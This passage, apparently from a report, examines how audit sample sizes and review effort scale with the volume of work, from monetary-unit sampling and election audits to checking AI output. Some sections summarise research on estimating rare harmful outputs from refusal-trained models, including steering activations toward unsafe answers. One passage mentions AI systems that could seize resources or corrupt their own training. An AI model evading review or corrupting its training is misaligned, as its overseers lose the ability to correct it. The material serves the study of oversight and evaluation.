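The worked example uses the Stringer bound, which does not rely on the normal curve. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to statisticians in 1963. He wanted a method that would give the same result for every sample without errors. The bound does this because it equals basic precision when the sample has no errors.

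The Stringer bound does well in simulations. In *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020) created ledgers of 700 to 10,000 items and drew 1,000 samples for each combination of error rate, taint and sample size. When all errors were overstatements, the Stringer bound, set at 95% confidence, was at or above the true misstatement at least 97.5% of the time in every setting but one. In that setting the rate was 94.4%, a difference from 95% small enough to be due to chance. The normal-curve bound was at or above the true misstatement less than 95% of the time in most settings, and only 78% of the time in the worst.

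However, the bound is often far too high, especially when errors are frequent but partial. Suppose 5% of the euros in the example ledger belong to invoices with a taint of 20%. The true misstatement is €1 million, a third of the tolerable amount. A sample of 100 contains five such errors on average, which give an upper bound of €4.5 million, so the ledger fails.

Most of the excess comes from basic precision, which assumes that any misstated invoices the sample missed are wholly wrong. That is the worst case, because the same total misstatement is easier to find when it consists of partial errors. If €3 million of invoices are fictitious, 100 draws miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the same €3 million misstatement came from taints of 40%, it would be spread over €7.5 million of invoices, and 100 draws would miss all of them about once in 2,500 tries. Berger and colleagues propose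 a bound that is usually lower and closer to 95% confidence. However, it can't be calculated when the sample contains no errors, which is the result an auditor hopes for when she plans a small sample.

The Stringer bound also assumes a limit on the error in each item. A ledger can't overstate a €10,000 invoice by more than €10,000, unless the company owes the customer money. Understatements have no such limit. When Berger and colleagues added understatements and used a version of the bound that subtracts them, it covered the true misstatement as little as 68% of the time. AI-written work usually has no recorded value that limits the damage. A reviewer could sample files in proportion to their length, but a fault in a short file may do more harm than its length suggests, and neither the sampling nor the bound would account for that.

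Nobody has proved that the Stringer bound always delivers the stated confidence at the sample sizes auditors use. Berger and colleagues cite a proof by Pap and van Zuijlen that it errs on the cautious side as samples become very large. For smaller samples, *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) notes that the bound can fall short when the accepted risk is above 50%, and that nobody knows whether it can at lower risks. The simulations are good reason to trust it at the usual risk of 5% or 10%. But three of the six firms in the survey go down to confidence levels between 30% and 40%, a risk of 60% to 70%, when their other evidence is strong. If they use the Stringer bound at those levels, the stated confidence isn't guaranteed.

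## When does the sample have to grow with the work after all?

The auditor of the €100 million ledger needs 100 draws because she tolerates a misstatement of €3 million, or 3%. If the ledger grows to €1 billion and she tolerates €30 million, she still needs 100 draws, but if she still tolerates only €3 million, she needs 1,000. IAASA's exception for samples based on money covers this second case. The growth exponent therefore depends on how much more error people will accept in a larger body of work.

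### From tolerance to exponent

At 95% confidence, the number of draws is *V* × 3.0 ÷ *T*, where *V* is the value of the population and *T* the tolerable misstatement. If *T* grows as *V*^*a*, the number of draws grows as *V*^(1−*a*), with a growth exponent of 1 − *a*. The table shows the results for three values of *a*, starting from the €100 million ledger.

| Value of the ledger | Draws if tolerance grows in proportion (*a* = 1) | Draws if tolerance grows as *V*^(2/3) | Draws if tolerance stays at €3 million (*a* = 0) |
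| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| €1 billion | 100 | 216 | 1,000 |
| €10 billion | 100 | 465 | 10,000 |
| €100 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

In the middle case, a ledger a thousand times as large needs a sample ten times as large, which is an exponent of 1/3. The auditor's tolerance rises from €3 million to €300 million but falls from 3% to 0.3% of the ledger. With a fixed tolerance, she draws one euro in every million however large the ledger gets, so her work grows in proportion to the ledger.

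The exponent can also exceed 1. If the work doubles and people halve the total error they accept, the sample quadruples. This could happen when an AI system that drafted internal notes starts drafting letters to patients as well.

### What auditors tolerate in practice

The middle column corresponds to a formula that accounting researchers attribute to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms:

materiality = 1.6 × (the greater of assets or revenue)^(2/3)

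The attribution is second-hand. *The Impact of Materiality*, a research review by Brennan and Gray (2005), takes it from a 1996 study by Petroni and Beasley, which uses insurers' net premiums as revenue. The review prints the last step as multiplication by two-thirds, which can't be right because materiality would then exceed the company's total assets. An exponent of two-thirds fits their description of a measure that increases with a firm's size but at a decreasing rate. These sources don't show how widely KPMG used the formula or whether it still does.

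For a company with $1 million in assets, the formula gives a materiality of $16,000, or 1.6%. For one with $1 billion, it gives $1.6 million, or 0.16%. If an auditor tested each company's assets with a single monetary-unit sample, relied on no other evidence and tolerated misstatement up to the full materiality amount, she would need 188 draws for the small company and 1,875 for the large one. If all prices doubled and the company did nothing differently, materiality would rise by only 59%, so the sample would grow by 26%.

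Simpler rules set materiality at a fixed percentage, such as 5% of profit before tax or 0.5% of revenue. The revenue rule keeps the sample the same size as revenue grows, but for a company with revenue of $100 billion it would allow $500 million of error, which many investors would want to know about. Under the profit rule, materiality doesn't track the amount of work. If a company's profit halves while it sends out as many invoices as before, its materiality also halves, so its auditor needs twice the sample.

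Whether an error counts as material also depends on which profit figure it is compared with. Enron's auditors waived $51 million of proposed corrections to the energy company's 1997 accounts as immaterial, although it had reported a profit of only $105 million. Brennan and Gray explain that the justification depended on measuring the errors against a "normalized" profit that left out large one-off charges.

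Auditors choose among these rules largely by judgement. McKee and Eilifsen, in *Current Materiality Guidance for Auditors*, noted that the auditing standards came with no formal guidance on applying materiality. Brennan and Gray summarise a study of Dutch auditors by Blokdijk and colleagues (2003), which found that materiality rose with the size of the client at a decreasing rate. The sample therefore grows with the size of the client, with an exponent above 0. The auditors also lowered materiality for clients close to breaking even.

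The best evidence on the materiality amounts auditors actually set comes from *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019), which used documents that the eight largest US audit firms had submitted to the PCAOB for inspection. The documents covered 4,284 yearly audits of 2,150 clients between 2005 and 2015. The most common benchmark was 5% of pretax income, but the amounts varied widely around it. Pretax income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in dollar materiality, and the weight of each varied with circumstances such as the client's financial performance.

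Materiality rises with size, so the fixed-tolerance case doesn't describe ordinary audits. The 90% figure can't distinguish between the other two cases, because materiality would follow size closely in both.

Choudhary and colleagues also placed each amount within a normal range for that client. Where materiality was nearer the top of the range, auditors worked fewer hours and proposed smaller corrections. In the extreme cases, the companies more often had to restate their accounts later, which suggests that the auditors had missed errors, not that the books were cleaner. The PCAOB picks audits for inspection partly because they look risky, so the sample may not represent all audits, although the researchers' tests for this bias eased their concern.

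### When only a fixed number of errors is acceptable

A checker may care about a number of bad items instead of an amount of money. Suppose *N* items contain *d* bad ones, and she wants a sample large enough to catch at least one. If she checks *n* items, then, as in the example of five wrong invoices among 100, her chance of missing every bad one is the product of *d* factors: 1 − *n*/*N*, 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), and so on.

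Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, simplify the product so that election officials can work with a pocket calculator. They replace the denominators *N*, *N* − 1 and so on by their average, *N* − (*d* − 1)/2. All the factors are then equal, and the chance of a miss is at most

(1 − *n* / (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2))^*d*

Setting this equal to the accepted risk β and solving for *n* gives

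*n* ≈ (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

The formula's result, rounded up, is provably never too small and, at any confidence up to 99.75%, at most three items too large. The table applies the formula at 95% confidence.

| Bad items to detect | Sample from 10,000 items | Sample from 1,000,000 items | Share checked in the larger population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of all items | 59 | 59 | 0.006% |
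| 100 | 294 | 29,512 | 3% |
| 5 | 4,507 | 450,719 | 45% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 950,000 | 95% |

When *d* stays fixed, the checker has to read a nearly constant share of the items, so the exponent is 1. Checking a fixed percentage is therefore the right rule for someone who tolerates a fixed number of bad items, though a poor one for someone who tolerates a fixed rate. The right percentage depends on the number tolerated. Aslam and colleagues point out that a 1% sample is adequate only if there are at least 300 bad items to find. In a county with 400 voting precincts, 10 of them bad, a 1% sample covers four precincts and would catch a bad one about one time in ten.

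If only one item is bad, the chance of missing it is the share of items left unchecked. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) gives the example of nine precincts, one of which has a miscount large enough to change the result. An audit of eight precincts chosen at random would still miss the miscount one time in nine, so auditors would have to count all nine for 95% confidence.

In an election audit, the tolerable error can be calculated from the winner's lead, because the error that matters is one that would reverse the result. Aslam and colleagues assume that nobody could shift more than 20% of the votes in a precinct without attracting attention. To create a false lead of 1% in a county of 400 precincts, someone would have to corrupt 10 of them, and auditors would need to check 103 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a state with 4,000 precincts and the same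 1% lead, they would need to check 117. But if the state lead is the same number of votes as the county lead, it is only 0.1% of the state's votes. Corrupting 10 precincts is then enough to create it, and auditors would need to check 1,035.

Very close results can therefore make a sample of ballots useless. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) shows that if 0.02% of ballots contained an error, a sample of 2,000 would have a 67% chance of containing no errors. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a sample of about 15,000 ballots.

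### Separate conclusions about parts of the work

People may also want more conclusions as the work grows. Under IAASA's standard, auditors can project results from one stratum only to that stratum, so separate conclusions about *k* groups need roughly *k* samples.

Suppose an AI company completes a million tasks in a year, 1,000 for each of 1,000 customers. At a 5% tolerable rate, its reviewers need to check 59 tasks to draw one conclusion about the whole million. That sample contains no tasks from most customers. If each customer wants assurance about their own tasks, the reviewers must check 57 from each, or 57,000 in all. This total stays almost the same if customers order more tasks, but it doubles if the number of customers doubles.

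Even 57 tasks per customer may be too few. At 95% confidence, a customer whose error rate is right at the limit has about a 5% chance of a clean sample. If all 1,000 customers were in that position, about 50 would wrongly get a clean report. To keep the chance of even one such report below 5%, the company would have to cut the risk per customer to 0.005%, which takes about 176 tasks from each. The number of extra tasks per customer grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of customers.

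### Low stakes and high stakes

For much AI work, the tolerance is naturally stated as a rate. If a model writes product descriptions for a shop, each bad one does a little harm, and the shop cares about the total. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), an essay on making AI systems act as people intend, defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a long period, much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition therefore excludes any system that could seize resources or corrupt its own training before people can correct it.

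A random sample is good at measuring an average, so a reviewer of low-stakes work can usually set a tolerable error rate and keep the sample the same size as the work grows. She can also accept some delay in finding errors. If a new kind of error appears this month, next month's sample will probably reveal it, and the damage done in between is small because the work is low-stakes.

Christiano's formal version is stricter than a fixed rate. Over *T* decisions, the system should do worse than an aligned one by no more than an amount proportional to

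ρ × delay × √*T*

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, and the delay is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. A hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss. He takes the bound from the theory of machine learning, as a target for what retraining should achieve, and concedes that the proof doesn't carry over to neural networks. If reviewers adopted it as their tolerable error, their sample would have to grow with the square root of the work. A team that needed 300 checks for 10,000 decisions would need about 3,000 for a million.

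He adds that low stakes can still be dangerous. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can get worse in many small steps. A larger sample would not help, because reviewers would approve the bad decisions they read.

He calls the other part of the problem "handling catastrophes". If one decision in 10,000 could delete a company's only copy of its records, the row for a single bad item applies. A reviewer would have to read 9,500 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding the bad one, so sampling would save her 5% of the work.

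Long tasks can create the same difficulty in work that looks low-stakes. Suppose one wrong step makes a whole task worthless, as it can in a mathematical proof, and a user tolerates 5% of tasks being worthless. If each task has 100 steps and errors occur independently, the tolerable error rate per step is about 0.05%, and a reviewer needs about 5,840 clean steps to confirm it. She could instead read 59 whole tasks, or 5,900 steps. With 1,000 steps per task, both step counts are about ten times as large. The reviewer's reading therefore grows in proportion to the length of the tasks, but not with the number of tasks the user orders.

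### Rare failures at scale

Developers who test a model before release want to draw conclusions about outputs that don't exist yet. If they check 3,000 outputs and find no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about 0.1%. Over a million uses, that still allows about 1,000 failures. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in *N* uses, the developers would need about 3*N* tests without a failure.

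Large models answer so many requests that this is a practical problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average it produces one harmful answer a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

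The researchers also measured how much a single test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A program judged the answers, and over so many draws even a few false alarms would inflate the higher figures. Still, testing one answer per request reveals little about what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing.

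If testing in proportion to use is too expensive, developers can try to predict rare failures from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model responds to each test query with the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually refuses. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Among the riskiest queries, the points lie close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger deployment would be.

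To test the method, they generated 100,000 queries designed to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

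An auditor couldn't use these forecasts as upper limits, because she accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad population, and in Jones and colleagues' tests the forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time. The saving also depends on the line staying straight beyond the range of the test, and they checked this over at most three orders of magnitude. They assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt.

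Later researchers have tried to measure the rare failures directly with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, harmless changes in the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one request is a poor guide to a whole deployment.

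Even with a twentyfold saving, some failures would require too large a sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities down to one in a billion, for which the rule of three would require three billion clean outputs. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive one-in-ten events.

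In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole responses. They score a batch of responses for severity, keep the prompts that gave the worst ones, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat until they reach the severity they care about. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the final event. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of how rare the failure is, so a failure ten times as rare adds one more stage instead of multiplying the number of tests by ten. They studied 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

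That growth rate is much better than plain sampling's, but it requires a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the failure. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which a program can score by counting words. A wrong clause in a contract may have no milder version that leads a search towards it, and someone who understands contracts has to read it to spot the error. Eshra and colleagues also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

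## Does the total effort of real audits grow more slowly than what is audited?

Audit hours rise with a company's size, but much less than proportionally. In the best direct evidence, from audits in the 1980s, a company with ten times the assets took a little under three times as many hours to audit. Sample-size formulas can't predict that figure, because an audit also includes planning, supervision and reporting, and because large companies differ from small ones in more than size.

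### Hours in 249 audits

Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, used one large accounting firm's records of 249 audits from 1986 to 1989. The clients were manufacturers, merchandisers and high-technology companies. The researchers counted only domestic hours, because audit rules and methods differ between countries. They sorted the clients by total assets into ten groups of equal size, six of which appear here.

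| Group of clients | Average assets | Average audit hours | Hours per $1 million of assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest tenth | $1.3 million | 257 | 193 |
| Third tenth | $3.9 million | 386 | 98 |
| Fifth tenth | $10.2 million | 527 | 52 |
| Seventh tenth | $24.2 million | 778 | 32 |
| Ninth tenth | $100 million | 1,314 | 13 |
| Largest tenth | $1 billion | 5,700 | 6 |

From the smallest group to the largest, assets rise by a factor of 764 and hours by a factor of 22, which gives an exponent of 0.47. Bell and colleagues also fitted a curve of the form

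hours = *c* × assets^*b*

to all 249 audits and found a growth exponent *b* of 0.44. On that curve, doubling a client's assets adds 36% to the hours.

The exponent was 0.52 for junior staff, 0.36 for seniors (the rank above them), 0.41 for managers and 0.45 for partners. Seniors do much of the detailed testing themselves in small audits but mostly supervise juniors in large ones, and the juniors' share of the hours rises from 32% to 55%. Delegation did little to hold down the partners' time, which rose from 19 hours in the smallest group to 293 in the largest. If expert judgement limits the checking of AI work, the partners' exponent is more relevant than the total.

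The fitted curve is least reliable for the largest clients. Between the first and ninth groups, the averages imply an exponent of 0.38, but between the ninth and tenth they imply 0.63. The curve explains only 55% of the variation in hours, while Bell and colleagues explained 83% with two straight lines, one for clients below $25 million in assets and one for the rest. On the line for large clients, every extra $1 million of assets adds 4.4 hours. As assets grow, the fixed part of the hours becomes a negligible share of the total, and the exponent approaches 1.

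Two giant clients, which took more than twice the hours of any other, strongly influence that result. Without them, a square-root curve fits the other 247 audits best. An exponent of about one half is therefore a fair summary for all but the very largest companies, though these audits can't show whether it also holds for the largest.

### Why the hours rise when a sample need not

Materiality explains part of the increase. If auditors let it grow as the two-thirds power of size, a single sample grows with an exponent of one third. Large companies also have more separate things to audit. Bell and colleagues tried 27 characteristics of clients and audits, and arrived at these estimates for clients above $25 million:

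| Characteristic of a large client | Change in audit hours |
| --- | --- |
| Each $1 million of assets | +1 |
| Each $1 million of assets, if the client is a public company with foreign operations | +5 |
| Each separate audit report | +78 |
| Complex operations (many sites or varied products) | +738 |
| Low inherent risk | −670 |

Suppose a private company with simple operations has $500 million of assets. If its assets double, the equation predicts about 530 more audit hours. If its assets stay the same but it goes public, starts foreign operations, becomes complex and needs four more audit reports, the equation predicts about 2,850 more hours, over five times as many. The equation explains 94% of the variation among large clients, but this overstates how well it predicts, because the researchers chose its variables by trying many combinations on the same data.

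Extra reports add work, which fits the rule that separate conclusions need separate samples. If the number of subsidiaries grew with the square root of assets, audit hours would too, even if no sample got larger.

Among small clients, the exponent is low because every audit includes a large fixed amount of work, such as planning and learning how the business works. The line for clients below $25 million starts at about 264 hours and rises by 24 hours per $1 million. A client with $5 million of assets therefore takes about 385 hours and one with $10 million about 506, which gives an exponent of 0.39, even though the hours beyond the fixed amount are strictly proportional to size. Auditors also told the researchers that some small clients keep such poor books that much of the audit consists of doing their accounting for them, which adds hours at the small end and lowers the exponent further.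 A low exponent among small clients is thus weak evidence that sampling saves effort.

### Assets, controls and fees

Assets are measured in money, but auditors check individual items such as invoices. A company with 1,000 times the assets of another may have far fewer than 1,000 times the invoices, because its invoices are larger. If the number of items grows as assets to the power 0.8, audit hours that grow as assets to the power 0.44 grow as the number of items to the power 0.55. If the number of items grew only as assets to the power 0.44, audit hours would grow in proportion to the number of items. That extreme seems unlikely, but Bell and colleagues report no transaction counts that would rule it out. Between the smallest and largest groups, their sales figures give an exponent of 0.47, the same as for assets, but sales are also measured in money.

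Large companies may also do more of the checking themselves. Albrecht, Miller and Murphy (2022) note in *Economies of Scale in the Audit Market* that large companies are more likely to have robust internal controls, which reduce the auditor's risk. Bell and colleagues found no detectable link between the quality of controls and audit hours once they had allowed for size. But allowing for size may hide the effect of relying on controls, because auditors did so to at least a moderate extent at about a fifth of the large clients and only 3% to 4% of the small ones. If controls do save auditors time, part of the checking has moved to the client's own staff, whose hours nobody counted. Similarly, an outside reviewer's hours on AI work could grow slowly because the company that runs the AI is doing more of the checking.

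Most later studies use fees, because audit firms don't publish their hours. Fees track hours closely but not exactly. In Bell and colleagues' data, the average fee per hour rose from $60 for the smallest clients to $73 for the largest, so between those groups fees grew with an exponent of 0.50 and hours with 0.47. Fees can also include a charge for risk or reflect what a client is willing to pay.

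Client size matters most across the fee studies. *Audit Fees*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Hay, Knechel and Wong, found consistent effects for many characteristics of clients and auditors, but others showed no clear pattern or mattered only in certain periods or countries. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the meta-analysis shows that nearly every fee model includes some measure of client size, which often explains over 70% of the variation in fees. In *The Key Determinants of Audit Fees* (2026), which covers non-financial companies in the Russell 3000 index of US shares from 2001 to 2023, total assets alone explain about 59%.

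These percentages measure how closely fees follow size, not how steeply fees rise with it, so the exponent can't be calculated from them. *The Key Determinants of Audit Fees* also fits straight lines in dollars, so its results can't be converted into a single exponent. Bell and colleagues' data on audit hours date from before auditors could analyse whole ledgers by computer, but they are still more informative on this question than the newer fee data.

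Albrecht and colleagues studied a different saving, which arises when an audit firm takes on more clients. They found that the average fee per million dollars of client assets falls at first, as firms spread the cost of training, software and specialists over more audits. Most firms or offices can achieve these savings with fewer than ten public clients. After that, the average fee levels off in most of their analyses, so twice the work costs about twice as much. An organisation that reviews AI work might get a similar one-off saving from writing good instructions and training its reviewers, but that wouldn't keep the exponent low as the work kept growing. Larger clients also pay less per million dollars of assets, so when a firm has both more clients and larger ones, this measure can't separate the two savings.

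In Bell and colleagues' sample, audits also took no fewer hours when the partner, manager or senior had spent more years on that client.

### Square roots of sites and tables of days

For some inspectors, a rule sets the exponent. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) wrote the rules for bodies that certify management systems, such as a company's procedures for controlling quality. For organisations with many sites, IAF (2023) sets the minimum number of visits in a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. A bank with 1,700 branches therefore needs at least 42 visits. The minimum is 0.6 times the square root for the yearly follow-up and 0.8 times for renewal after a good record.

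Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced the forum on January 1, 2026, according to NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). UKAS (2026), the British accreditation service, lists the multi-site document among those the new body reissued with no substantive change, so the square-root rule still applies.

The IAF doesn't state a tolerable error rate or confidence level for this rule, but the sampling formulas can supply them. The table shows how many failing sites the certifier still can't rule out at 95% confidence if she picks every site at random and finds no serious failure.

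| Sites | Visits | Failing sites she can't rule out | Share of all sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 24% |
| 1,700 | 42 | 115 | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 293 | 2.9% |

The square root would be the right rule for someone who tolerates a number of failing sites that also grows roughly with the square root of the total. IAF doesn't justify the rule this way, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept 40% failing sites in a small chain but only 3% in a large one. In practice, the random sample is even weaker, because only a quarter of the visits have to be random. The certifier chooses the rest to be as different from each other as possible, taking account of complaints and earlier results. If the bank's certifier visited 11 random branches and found no failures, a failure rate of nearly 24% would still be possible.

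The certifier also has evidence from the central office, which she always audits, and from the internal audits that the organisation must run at every site. A major failure at any site blocks the certificate for the whole organisation until the failure is corrected. IAF allows sampling only where sites do very similar work. Otherwise the certifier must visit every site in the first audit, so the number of visits is proportional to the number of sites.

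A square-root rule also lets people reduce the audit work by changing what counts as a site. European Accreditation's *IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* (2021) deals with a certifier whose client had 26 sites with five employees each. The rule required six visits of 1.5 days, or nine days plus the time for the central office. The certifier merged three sites into one on paper, which left 24 sites and five visits, and cut the time to as little as 7.5 days. European Accreditation ruled against this. A similar rule for AI work would need a fixed definition of a task, because otherwise a company could reduce its reviews by bundling tasks.

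A table in IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) sets the length of each audit. For a first audit of a quality system, the starting point is 1.5 days for 5 staff, 6 days for 85, 11 days for 625 and 22 days for 10,700. Over the whole range, audit days grow as the number of staff raised to the power 0.35. The exponent falls from about 0.49 below 85 staff to 0.24 above 625, where a workforce 17 times as large needs only twice as many days.

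IAF gives no statistical derivation for this table either. Certifiers treat its figures as averages, add time for high-risk work such as making medicines, and may cut the time by at most 30%. They can also count fewer employees if many do the same repetitive job, which makes sense if the auditor is studying procedures. A call centre with 1,000 people following one script has about as many procedures as one with 100. IAF was still reviewing or revising the document when it handed responsibility to its successor.

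Factory inspectors take larger samples from larger lots too, but on a statistical basis. In the 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1, the international standard for accepting or rejecting lots of goods, the usual sample is 80 items for a lot of 1,200 and 500 for a lot of 150,000. Between those two sizes, the sample grows as the lot size to the power 0.38. Under the plans for an acceptable defect rate of 1%, the inspector passes the lot with up to 2 defective items in 80, or up to 10 in 500. If 5% of the items are defective, the smaller lot still passes about 23% of the time, and the larger one less than 0.1% of the time.

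The larger lot would need only about 80 checks, rather than 500, to match the risk of the smaller one. The extra checks reduce the risk of a wrong decision, which is worthwhile because wrongly accepting 150,000 items does more harm than wrongly accepting 1,200. Someone in charge of checking AI work could reasonably do the same and let the sample grow slowly with the volume, even though a fixed tolerable rate doesn't require it.

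### When making the list costs more than checking the sample

A random sample requires a sampling frame, and making one can take far more work than the sample itself. A company's ledger already lists its invoices, but paper ballots come in bags, with no list of them. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) models the hours that American states would need for a risk-limiting audit, a check with a preset maximum chance of letting a wrong result stand. The frame is a list of how many ballots each batch contains. Scanners produce these numbers automatically, but the audit is supposed to work even if the scanners are faulty or hacked, so auditors normally count the ballots by hand.

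Fuller and colleagues assume that making the list takes 3.11 seconds per ballot, which covers unpacking, stacking and counting. For California's 16.1 million ballots, that is nearly 14,000 hours. If the winner leads by 3%, auditors using the most efficient method then compare only 263 ballots with the scanners' records, which takes a little over four hours at about a minute each. The researchers estimate that in large states with moderate leads, making the list takes up 95% to 99% of the total audit time. The time spent on the sample hardly grows with the number of ballots (an exponent of about 0), but the time spent on the list grows in proportion to it (an exponent of 1), so the total time grows almost in proportion too.

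The exact hours depend on the assumed pace. Connecticut's pilot audits counted 895 to 1,469 ballots an hour, which is consistent with the model. Rhode Island counted 4,800 an hour, but its method relied on software. Even at Rhode Island's pace, California would need about 3,400 hours for the list.

Auditors can't accept a list of batch sizes that is only nearly right, because errors about as large as the winner's lead are enough to make the audit fail. Suppose one batch holds 49 ballots, all for Smith, and another holds 51, all for Jones, so Jones has won by two votes. If the list swaps the two sizes, auditors who use it will draw from Smith's batch slightly too often, and their sample will tend to confirm that Smith won.

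Fuller and colleagues propose a cheaper way to test the list, which combines the scanners' precise but untrusted counts with a rough measurement that the auditors can trust:

1. The auditors weigh each batch or measure the height of the stack, which gives its size to within about 5%. They reject the scanners' list if any count is too far from this measurement. Any remaining error in a batch is then at most 10%.
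2. They draw batches at random, with chances proportional to the listed sizes, and count the ballots in those batches by hand.
3. If every count agrees closely with the list, they conclude that inaccurate batches hold only a small share of the ballots, by the same zero-error formula as for a clean sample of invoices.
4. They work out how much the remaining errors could distort the sample, subtract that from the winner's lead, and check more ballots to make up for the smaller lead.

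In the California example, the auditors count about 21,000 ballots, or about 23 average-sized batches, instead of 16.1 million. The sample grows from 263 ballots to 836. The whole audit takes 32 hours, less than 1/400 of the time it takes with a full count. The number of batches needed depends on the lead and hardly at all on the size of the state. With a lead of 0.5%, the time in California still falls by a factor of 41.

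However, the 32 hours cover only the hand counts and the sampled ballots. The auditors must also weigh or measure every batch, and California's ballots would fill about 18,000 batches of average size. At a minute per batch, this would add 300 hours and reduce the saving from a factor of more than 400 to about 40. This work still grows in proportion to the number of ballots, though it takes far less time per ballot than counting. The test is also strict, because a single batch outside the close limit makes the audit inconclusive, and for a batch of 100 ballots the listed number has to be exactly right.

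The saving also applies only to ballots that election workers don't already have to handle for another reason. Workers must open each mailed envelope and record the voter, so counting those ballots adds little work.

For AI work, software can log every task as it happens, so making the list takes almost no effort. A reviewer who doesn't trust that software is in the same position as the election auditor. She could compare the log with a rough independent measure, such as the bill for computing time, but the comparison wouldn't reveal small omissions.

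### Errors that only appear in pairs

Some errors can't be seen in any single item, and to detect these the sample itself has to grow. Fuller and colleagues encountered such an error when they tried to make audits easier in places where voters feed their own ballots into a scanner. These scanners drop the ballots into a bin in random order to protect privacy, so an auditor who starts from the scanner's record of a vote has to search through half a batch, on average, to find the matching ballot. The researchers suggest that the auditor instead draw a ballot at random, read the identifier that the scanner printed on it, and look up the record with that identifier.

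This creates a loophole. If a hacked scanner prints the same identifier on several ballots, they all match one record. The hacker can then fill the spare records with invented votes, and no auditor will look them up because no ballot carries their identifiers. Every ballot the auditor draws will still agree with its record, so she has to check separately that identifiers rarely repeat.

She can only notice a repeated identifier if she draws two ballots that share it. A sample of *k* ballots contains about *k*²/2 pairs, and a population of *N* ballots contains about *N*²/2. If *D* of those pairs share an identifier, the sample will contain on average

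*D* × *k*² / *N*²

of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this average must be about 3. If the number of such pairs is a fixed fraction κ of the ballots, so that *D* = κ*N*, the required sample is

*k* ≈ √(3*N*/κ)

With κ at 1%, the auditor needs to draw about 17,300 ballots from a million, or 173,000 from 100 million. She can find an ordinary error by drawing one ballot, but here she must also draw the matching ballot, which is less likely when there are more ballots. The sample can still grow more slowly than the population, because each additional ballot she draws can match any of those she has already drawn. The same arithmetic explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

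The table gives the sample sizes that Fuller and colleagues calculate for a lead of 1%, assuming the list of batches is accurate. In the polling method, auditors ignore the scanner's records and check whether the sampled ballots favour the reported winner.

| Population | Ballots cast | Sample for polling | Sample when auditors start from the ballot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average congressional district | 354,000 | 89,000 | 20,000 |
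| Connecticut | 1.7 million | 89,000 | 40,000 |
| Georgia | 5 million | 89,000 | 68,000 |
| Florida | 11 million | 89,000 | 99,000 |
| California | 16.1 million | 89,000 | 120,000 |

The last column grows with an exponent of 0.47. The new method needs 55% fewer ballots than polling in Connecticut but a third more in California, so polling, which has the smaller exponent, needs fewer ballots only when the population is large enough. A reviewer of AI work would face the same growth if she were looking for pairs of documents that contradict each other or count the same result twice, since each document can look correct on its own.

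## What does it take to check one sampled piece of AI work, and what is missed?

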